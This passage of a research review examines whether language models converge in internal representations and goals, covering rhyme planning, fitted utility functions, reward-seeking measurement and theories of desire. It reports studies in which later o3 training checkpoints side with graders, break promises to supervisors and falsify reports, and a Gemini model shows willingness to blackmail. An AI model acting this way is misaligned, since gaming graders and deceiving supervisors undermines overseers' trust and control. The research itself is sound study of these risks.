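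In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break at about layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads. Passing the other rhyme through only those heads changed the second line in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced everything at the line break in the best layer. Both figures come from only five pairs of lines.

Size alone cannot explain which models can be steered at the line break, since Gemma 2 9B can be and Llama 3.1 70B cannot. Ma and Rui do not determine what makes Gemma 3 27B different.

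### Plans that appear with scale

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model plans only if it represents a later word, and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next.

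The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. It had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features, but far fewer were active when the models made a mistake. Making these features five times as strong corrected many of the mistakes. In a related task, smaller models could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", because they did not use the number to choose the verb.

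Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of the whole line in couplets, even in the largest model. The rhyme has little influence on how the model begins the second line. Near the end, features that mark the end of a line of verse cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the features for this sound changed the rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words written under steering did not set up the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

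This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found that the words before a rhyme lead to it in all their models, including Qwen3, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which pushed it strongly towards the new rhyme whatever words came before. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes a small effect of the words before the rhyme easier to detect. But a line could pass their test even if the model had adapted only its last few words to the rhyme, since "in the" already makes "night" more likely.

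Both results would make sense if most models plan a phrase ahead rather than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen did occasionally find features for a specific word that prepare short phrases such as "in the night", and they found them more often in larger models. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward, and these mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

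### How universal is planning?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and say it is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Their experiments do show that one procedure works in 23 models that differ in size, design and training data. These models are more varied than those in the Sokoban studies, but the procedure tests for less than those studies did.

The evidence supports the first of the three grades of convergence. Every model encodes the sound of the rhyme word in a way that a simple vector can change. The evidence at the line break, where the information would more clearly belong to a plan, supports this grade only for some models, mainly larger ones.

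Each steering vector, like the cheese vectors, came from the model it was used on, so successful steering does not show whether the models share a geometry for rhymes. One could test this by averaging each model's activations for each of the ten rhymes and checking whether the same rhymes lie close together in every model, for example whether -ight is nearer to -ake than to -ing.

The same fact leaves open whether rhyme vectors have the same function in different models. To use one model's vector in another, an experimenter would first need to fit a map between the two models, as in the stitching of driving agents, preferably using lines that contain neither of the rhymes being tested. If a translated vector for -ight still changed the rhyme, the models would share the vector's function as well as the ability to plan rhymes.

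The circuits found so far differ in some respects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use the line break, while most of the other models do not. The five heads in Gemma 3 27B bring the rhyme to the line break, while the two in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the end of the first line to the words of the second, so they are not obvious counterparts. Even within Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question, so the model has no single mechanism for planning.

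A shared circuit also would not mean that two models tend to write the same line. After a first line that ends in "brick", one might habitually choose "trick" and another "thick", even if both retrieved the rhyme sound in the same way. The success rates in these experiments measure how reliably a model reaches a rhyme set by the prompt or the experimenter, so two models could score equally well even if they never favored the same word.

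## Whether preferences converge across language models

Unlike the rhyming experiments, forced choices can show what a language model favours when nobody has set it a target. An experimenter can ask a model thousands of times which of two outcomes it would prefer, then compare its answers with another model's, much as Brown and Young tabulated the choices of their maze agents. The results are the best evidence so far that models converge on something like goals.

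### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put such questions to 18 open and five proprietary language models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B".

The researchers then looked for a utility function, a number for each outcome such that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they assumed that the utility of an outcome o varies around a mean μ(o) with a variance σ²(o), following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is then

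P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is called a Thurstonian model. Fitting it means finding the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

This hypothetical example uses three outcomes: global poverty falls by 10 per cent, the model receives a kayak, and the model receives $10. The model answers each question 20 times, and every variance is ½, so the denominator is 1.

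| Pair | First outcome chosen | Difference implied by this pair alone | Fitted difference | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty falls, kayak | 18 of 20 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 89% |
| Kayak, $10 | 14 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Poverty falls, $10 | 19 of 20 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 96% |

The first two differences add up to slightly more than the third, so no set of utilities matches all three pairs exactly. A least-squares fit spreads the error among them. Only the differences between utilities matter, so we can centre the utilities on zero, which gives 0.98 for the fall in poverty, −0.25 for the kayak and −0.72 for the $10. If the model had usually preferred the $10 to the fall in poverty, its preferences would have formed a cycle, which no three utilities could have matched.

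In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, less than 1 per cent of triples of options formed cycles, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a coin toss decided each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles. Utility functions fitted to the models' choices also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. Such a function may or may not count as a goal, but it summarises many choices that no one trained the model to make consistently.

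### Larger models agree more

Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of models by taking the cosine similarity between the two models' lists of mean utilities. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, in several model families. Models with neighbouring scores also differed less from each other at the top of the range than at the bottom. The researchers call this utility convergence. They show the similarities in a heat map but do not give a single number for the rise.

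Two unrelated lists of 500 utilities would rarely have a similarity above 0.09, so chance alone doesn't explain high values. But a high value doesn't require agreement about much. Suppose a second model gives the fall in poverty a utility of 1.10, the kayak −0.80 and the $10 −0.30. It disagrees with the first model about which gift is better, yet the cosine similarity between the two models' utilities is 0.86, because both put the fall in poverty far above either gift. The list includes both asteroids and kayaks, so any model that understands the sentences will agree with the others about a good deal. The same problem arose with pictures, where networks agreed on rough categories and much less on fine distinctions.

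Another result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests that the agreement extends to questions on which informed people disagree. They fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and most of the language models clustered together again.

A more awkward alternative is noise. Small models answer less consistently, so more of the variation in their fitted utilities is accidental, and accidents don't correlate between models. If r is the correlation between two models' underlying preferences, the correlation we can expect to observe is roughly

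r · √(q_A · q_B),

where q is the reliability of each model's utilities, the share of their variation that isn't noise. With r = 0.8, two small models with reliabilities of 0.4 would show a correlation of 0.32, and two large ones with reliabilities of 0.9 would show 0.72. The similarity would more than double although the underlying agreement stayed the same. Since Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent with scale, at least part of the rise in similarity should come from this. One could check by fitting each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its answers, and dividing out the unreliability. If small models simply have no preferences about most of the outcomes, though, there is no hidden agreement to recover, and "convergence" would be a fair word for the appearance of similar preferences where there were none.

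### Wording and order

Critics of this kind of measurement have mostly objected that its results depend on the prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem, where one person can be sacrificed to save several, and about a variant where that person has to be pushed off a footbridge. Changes to the prompt shifted the share of answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper argues that no version of the prompt shows better than the others what the model is really disposed to endorse.

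Mazeika and colleagues had tested their own method against such changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation, rephrased the questions, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the questions after long extracts from software-engineering tasks. The utilities remained highly correlated across all these variations, but they ran these tests only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

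The two findings are compatible. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can stay high even if the answers to a few close questions reverse, and it doesn't change if all the utilities rise or fall by the same amount. So the broad ranking is probably robust, at least in those two models, but a claim about one dilemma needs to be tested with several wordings of it.

The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers from choices how much a model would pay for a feature, also found an order bias in every model it tested. In the smaller models, the bias was so strong that the experimenters couldn't fit their statistical model to the choices.

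Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's habit of choosing the same letter, even when the two outcomes are swapped, as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids it. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50 per cent. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without averaging, as we would expect if the models were close to indifferent. This is good evidence for their interpretation in the larger models. But for a small model that answers "A" to nearly everything, averaging yields a flat utility function whether the model is indifferent or hasn't processed the question.

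### From stated choices to action

Answering a forced-choice question has no consequences for a model, so the model may not act as its answers suggest. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures measure whether a model's statements agree with each other, not whether it would act on them.

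*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refits utilities of this kind and reports a gap between them and behaviour. Poor fit doesn't explain the gap. Saving more people of the same country or religion, or more animals of the same species, should always have a higher utility than saving fewer. The rank correlation between number saved and utility averaged 0.9998, and the lowest for any combination of model and type of outcome was 0.9979. A model can evidently rank outcomes by number saved almost perfectly without the ranking acting as an incentive.

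*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models from US and Chinese companies and found that their value profiles converge, including when the questions were not in English. But its subtitle pairs this "convergent morality" with "divergent action". A model's descriptions of its own values depended moderately on the wording of the prompt, while its decisions in concrete scenarios were very stable. If models are more alike in the values they state than in how they act, then the similarity of their fitted utilities overstates how far their goals have converged.

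### Siding with the grader

Researchers can also change what a model believes about the consequences of its action and observe whether it acts differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study a motive that reinforcement learning might produce in many models. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores each answer. A model may learn to do what the task's designers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two can't be told apart as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended.

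Reward-seeking is easily confused with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that learned to score by spinning in circles. The boat hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects to be caught is seeking reward without hacking it.

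Højmark and colleagues had to alter beliefs without putting them in the prompt, where a capable model might recognise a test. They therefore trained a model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards one Python style, such as list comprehensions, and users who prefer the alternative, explicit loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

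Δ = logit R(grader wants them, users don't) − logit R(users want them, grader doesn't),

where logit p is the log odds of p. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials, models told about one party's preference assumed that the others shared it.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weaker training and to the fact that the original model already leaned that way.

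They then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The measure changed little when the conflict was between two of those parties, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

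The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described the grader as rewarding either finished tasks or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and Δ is calculated from these rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
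|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the belief doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

These checkpoints all come from one run, so they show a motive growing stronger in one model but not whether other models develop it too. Evidence from other models is mixed. Redwood Research had trained two models to hack their rewards, and Højmark and colleagues measured how far each shifted its use of comprehensions towards the grader's preference. The average shift was larger after this training in both models, but it rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published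 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the effect.

Even if many models became reward-seekers, they might have less in common than the label suggests. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their measure cannot separate the two kinds of model while a grader is present, but they could behave very differently once the grader is gone. Two companies' graders may also reward different things, so models that each sought their own grader's approval could act differently despite sharing a motive.

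### Why varied training might favour it

Several researchers have recently tried to predict which traits reinforcement learning will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. For a trait that appears in a share p of a model's answers, this covariance is

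p(1 − p)d,

where d is the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. If d = 0.4, the covariance is 0.1 for a trait in half of the answers, 0.008 for one in 2 per cent of them, and zero for one that never appears. The grader need not reward the trait itself. In the paper's toy simulation, reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action, but a trait that happened to go with quality spread anyway, and one that went with poor quality declined.

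Two models trained with the same grader could therefore end up with different traits because they started with different ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards. Training could still change that frequency greatly, and the prediction improved when it included the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

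Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among N environments. In each environment, it can earn the same reward through a skill that works only there or through a general strategy, and every update adds 0.01 to the log odds of both. The general strategy gains 10 because every environment strengthens it, while each local skill gains only 10/N. If the general strategy starts out a thousand times less likely than a local skill, it stays that way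 with one environment. With four environments, its relative odds rise by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800, making it more likely than any local skill. With ten, it ends up about eight times as likely as any local skill.

The calculation assumes that the model already uses the general strategy occasionally, that this strategy earns as much reward as the local skills, and that practising it in one environment strengthens it equally in all the others. In the more developed toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater diversity can also make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

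Such models predict that general strategies will beat local ones, but they don't single out reward-seeking. Careful reasoning is also useful everywhere, and so is a disposition to work out what the designers intended and do it. Training can favour reward-seeking over that disposition only where the grader and the designers disagree. Varied training may therefore make language models converge on general motives without determining which one, and a small difference in how often graders make mistakes could greatly affect which one emerges.

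### Preferences inside the models

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' activations. They showed a model one outcome at a time and used the same forced choices to train a linear probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In the larger models, the best probes predicted held-out choices nearly as accurately as utilities fitted to each outcome separately. The probes were more accurate at deeper layers.

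The larger models converge in the information they encode, since a linear probe can read from each model's activations roughly how highly it will rank an outcome. The probe might instead be detecting how favourably people write about such outcomes, which would usually give the same ranking. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations changes the models' choices, and they leave such interventions to future work.

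There is some causal evidence that models are motivated to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes distinguished training environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. By the standards used for maze agents, this is a target representation that the model uses. However, a model that aimed to ignore its grader might also need such a representation, so having one doesn't establish a motive to please the grader.

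Neither result shows that the models share a geometry or function. Similar utilities show only that two models make similar choices, and the directions that the probes read could be arranged quite differently relative to each model's other representations. To test for shared geometry, one could remove differences of topic and then compare which outcomes lie close together in each model. Otherwise, a welcome gift and an unwelcome one might count as alike merely because both are gifts. To test for shared function, one could translate the utility direction from one model to another, as suggested for rhyme vectors, and add the translated direction while the second model reads one of two options. The direction would have the same function in both models if the second model then chose that option more often and a translated direction for something unrelated, such as sentence length, had no such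 effect.

There is a hint that traits may not carry over so easily between models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even if the text is unrelated to the trait. This occurs between models that started from the same initial weights. If a common start is necessary, the way a trait is encoded probably depends on those weights, and a direction found in one family of models might mean nothing in another without a good translation.

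### Common data or common capability

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences converge because their pre-training data overlap. If so, the convergence reflects the internet text they share more than their intelligence, and a capable model trained on other text could have quite different preferences. If capability itself causes the convergence, we should expect future models to share these preferences almost regardless of their training data.

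Two of the researchers' own experiments are evidence that capability alone isn't enough to make preferences converge. In one, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The correlation between its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, but between Sanders and Donald Trump it was only 0.13. So a model with the same capability can have nearly unrelated preferences depending on whom it is prompted to play. Chat models may be converging in the character they adopt by default.

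In the other experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and a second training objective kept its general language ability from changing much. Preferences can therefore change a good deal while capability stays about the same.

Even if the models' pre-training text differed, similar training afterwards could have given them similar preferences. All the models in the convergence comparison were chat models, which developers train further on example conversations. These examples often come from other models. Engels and Nanda traced two odd behaviours of a Gemini model, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the "teacher" model that had written its training answers. For some small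 sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, but leaving out the prompts did not. Models from rival companies could therefore share preferences if they learned from the same teacher, or from different teachers that had both learned from the same model. This makes the agreement between US and Chinese models weaker evidence of independent convergence than it first appears.

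Comparing each chat model with its version before chat training would show how much that training adds to the agreement between models. A cleaner experiment would train small and large models on two bodies of text that teach the same facts and skills but express different values. It would use several random seeds for each, because maze agents trained the same way sometimes preferred different objects. If shared data explain the convergence, large models trained on the same text would agree closely, but those trained on different texts would agree no more than small ones do. If capability explains it, the preferences of models trained on different texts would become more similar as the models grew, even after correcting for noise in the small models' answers.

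## Whether a goal is a readable feature or a disposition

Language models with similar preferences may or may not encode them in similar ways. One argument holds that finding out would reveal little about their goals, because comparing internal features cannot show whether two systems have the same goal. The argument has three premises.

1. Findings of universality compare how networks respond internally to the same inputs.
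2. A goal is what a system would bring about across a range of circumstances.
3. Many different internal arrangements can produce the same goal in this sense.

If a goal is a disposition, it is easy to construct two networks that represent everything alike but have opposite goals, or two that share a goal but have entirely different representations.

### Opposite goals with the same features

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, choose between rooms. Both represent a room by how many pieces of cheese and how many lamps it contains. To score a room, A multiplies these two numbers by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results, so it counts cheese and ignores lamps. B uses the weights (−1, 0), so each piece of cheese lowers the score. Each agent enters the room it scores higher.

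| Room | Features in both agents | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces of cheese, one lamp | (3, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| One piece of cheese, two lamps | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

A enters the first room and B the second, yet a comparison of their features would find no difference. Comparing the distances between their scores would also miss it, because the two rooms' scores are 2 apart in each agent. For any number of rooms, B's scores are A's with the sign reversed, which leaves all the distances between rooms unchanged. Each room therefore has the same nearest neighbour in both agents, and their CKA is 1.

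Even a comparison of the agents' outputs can miss the difference between them. Suppose the agents choose with some randomness, so that when A enters the first room of a pair with probability p, B enters it with probability 1 − p. Across many pairs, the distances between B's probabilities are the same as the distances between A's. A comparison based on those distances would therefore give a perfect score to two agents that prefer opposite rooms whenever the amounts of cheese differ. Detecting the difference requires a measure that keeps track of sign, such as how often the agents choose the same room, or the cosine similarity between their fitted utilities, which would be −1.

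### The same behaviour from a table and a planner

A maze of 25 squares with fixed walls illustrates the reverse case. The mouse can be on any square and the cheese on any other, which makes 600 situations. One agent looks up its move in a table with 600 entries. Another has a map and works out the shortest route each time, and the two agents always make the same move.

Suppose the planner represents a situation by four numbers, the row and column of the mouse and of the cheese, while the table agent activates a different one of 600 units for each situation. Any two situations are then equally far apart in the table agent. The CKA between the two agents is about 0.08, the same as if the situations were shuffled at random. A researcher using CKA would therefore find no convergence, even though the two agents always act the same way.

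An experiment in Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) seems to show the same thing in trained networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that a goal can take so many internal forms that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

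The result may reflect the limits of the probes more than what the weights contain. A network's behavior depends on how its weights combine. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) multiply it by −6. No weighted sum of w₁ and w₂ separates the two groups, just as no weighted sum separated black discs from white ones in the Othello networks. Larger networks have many more equivalent settings, because their hidden units can also swap places. Yet someone who ran each network on a few inputs could probably tell which task it had learned, so the weights must contain that information in some form.

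Dispositions generally have a physical basis. Glass and ice are fragile for different reasons, but each is fragile because of its structure. Likewise, a network's design and weights determine its output for every input, or the probability of each possible output. Two networks with different dispositions must therefore differ in their design or weights, even if no single feature corresponds to the difference.

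Fewer arrangements are also possible when the agent must handle a wider range of circumstances. If someone closes a corridor, the planner finds a way around, but the table sends the mouse into a wall. A table that covered every combination of 20 open or shut doors would need about 629 million entries, so an agent with limited memory has to compute its moves. Shared design and training can narrow the possibilities further, as they seem to have done in the five Sokoban networks that learned much the same planning algorithm from different random seeds. The table and the planner show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to how two separately trained networks will differ.

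A goal may also depend on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. Whether its goal is cheese or yellow things may depend on where it lives, so two identical networks in different surroundings could count as having different goals. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can often avoid this problem by describing only what depends on the system itself, such as a search for "the yellow thing around here".

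### What stitching can reveal

Universality findings based on nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA compare models' internal responses. Stitching also tests how one model's later stages use another's features. If an experimenter connects agent A's features to agent B's scoring stage, the combined agent avoids cheese, whereas A seeks it using the same features and its own scoring stage. The two agents therefore have the same information about the rooms but use it differently.

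An adapter can hide this difference if the experimenter fits it on the wrong inputs. Suppose that both agents also give lamps a positive weight, so that A's weights for cheese and lamps are (1, 1) and B's are (−1, 1). Suppose also that the adapter is a single number that multiplies A's scores to predict B's. In rooms with cheese and no lamps, B's scores are the negative of A's, so an adapter of −1 predicts them perfectly by reversing the sign, which hides the disagreement about cheese. In rooms with lamps and no cheese, the two agents' scores are equal and the best adapter is 1. For the room with three pieces of cheese and one lamp, this second adapter predicts that B's score is 4, but it is actually −2.

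The experimenter should therefore fit the adapter on neutral inputs, where the agents' goals do not conflict, and test it on inputs where they might. With language models, the neutral inputs could be passages about chemistry or the weather. A failed conversion could mean that the goals differ, or only that the second model encodes the value of some things in another format. A reversed goal should make the converted scores wrong in a consistent direction, while a difference in format would more likely scramble them.

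The test inputs also have to engage the goal. If a goal is one of the dispositional attitudes that Chalmers locates in a network's weights, it may leave no trace in the activations on most inputs. Two networks with different goals might match on a thousand captioned photographs because none of the photographs engaged either goal.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis, arguing that similarity scores cannot establish even what an internal state represents. They start with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. If dogs normally trigger a state but a horse in poor light sometimes does too, correlation alone doesn't tell us whether the state represents dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". They look for the answer in how later parts of the system use the state, and recommend studying what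 activations do in particular tasks. Their argument is a reason to prefer causal tests for perceptual concepts as well as for goals.

If such tests succeeded for every part of two networks, including the stages that turn scores into actions, the networks would have to choose alike. Internal agreement can therefore show that two networks share goals, if it covers the whole computation and preserves its direction. Existing comparisons of representations fall well short of this.

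### What it takes to want something

The idea that a goal is what a system would bring about comes from dispositionalism, one of several theories of desire that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *AI Wellbeing*. Robert Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly holds that to believe something is to be disposed, given one's desires, needs and circumstances, to act as if it were so.

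Since these accounts define belief and desire through each other, a few actions rarely determine either. A mouse that runs to an empty corner may want to be in the corner, or it may want cheese and believe there is some there. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary what the mouse can detect and see which actions change. Neither account requires any particular inner state for having a belief or desire.

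Timothy Schroeder rejects this view but calls it the "standard theory" of desire. A common objection is that a disposition to act can exist without any wanting. Warren Quinn imagines being disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he has no interest in what is on. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes what people are disposed to pursue from what genuinely attracts them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this distinction for AI systems, on which an action reflects genuine attraction only if it results from reasoning towards the system's basic goals. On this version, the planner in the maze might want cheese while the table wants nothing, so identical behaviour would not show that they have the same goal.

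Daniel Dennett's interpretationism also starts from behaviour. A system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and better than treating it as a mechanism does. On this view, several interpretations can be equally good. Some versions of interpretationism also let the interpreter use facts about what happens inside the system. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, whose interpreter had only a person's behaviour to go on, with David Lewis, whose interpreter could use every physical fact about the person.

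Representationalists reject the second premise more directly. For Fodor, a desire is an inner state that has content and causal powers and behaves roughly as common sense expects desires to behave. Some AI systems fit this description literally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the simulated town of Smallville, whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model. Each program stores its memories and aims as English sentences and uses them to plan its day, so an experimenter could learn its goals by opening a text file. One inhabitant aimed to hold a Valentine's Day party, and went around town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do there.

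But the sentence counts as a desire only because of how the program uses it. If the program treated the same sentence as a forecast, the agent might expect a party without organising one. Chalmers similarly points out that if the features for "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. So even if wanting requires an inner state with the right content, one also has to find out how the rest of the system uses that state, which again means looking at what the system would do in different circumstances.

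Experimenters can train a probe for Othello boards on labelled examples because they know where the discs are. Chalmers observes that it is not obvious how to extend this method to goals without independent information about them. That information would mostly have to come from the system's behaviour, so a goal probe would only be as good as the behavioural tests used to label its examples.

Philosophers have drawn on both approaches in discussing language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether models only pass on meanings that people gave to their words, as a library does. They defend this view against the objection that models write new text, but think it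 faces a harder problem when models seem to refer to new things. An interpretationist could solve this problem by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model, provided these explain what it writes.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett's idea can be made into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some utility function U predicts its decisions. For every level of success that is possible, they take the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. They then score the system's actual policy π by the best prediction that any of these policies, π̂, makes of it:

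MEG_U(π) = max over π̂ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π̂(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The second logarithm is the score for blind guessing, so a system that acts at random gets zero.

In their simplest example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if not. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing with equal odds gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19.

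The set of predictions also includes policies that work against the goal, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same score as one that moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG | With sign |
|---|---|---|
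| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Agents A and B would look equally goal-directed towards cheese in the middle column. A behavioural measure can therefore miss a reversed goal, as a comparison of representations can, although the problem is easy to fix in the behavioural case.

Choosing the right utility function is difficult. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the best policies scored lower on goal-directedness towards the official reward, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, because the agents went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they were aiming for those squares in particular.

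The score also depends on the situations tested. The corner network would get the same score for seeking the corner as for seeking the cheese in its training mazes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes, and that knowing the algorithm inside a network might help identify the true goal.

A model that lacks skill can look as if it lacks a goal. In the text grids that Arghal and colleagues used, the language model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew, though its instructions stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues (2025) deal with this by estimating what a model can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best use of those abilities. Another check is to change the task without making it harder. When Arghal and colleagues mirrored or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, the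 model's performance did not change significantly. This is some evidence of a stable disposition to reach the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such measures find an objective property. They argue that in a maze without cheese, every route is as good as any other, so an observer cannot tell wandering from a search for cheese. MEG is zero here, which seems right if it measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides. A more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. Swapping the cheese for bread can separate some of these goals, but a finer distinction always remains.

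Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard calculation assumes a single agent. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, and they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead.

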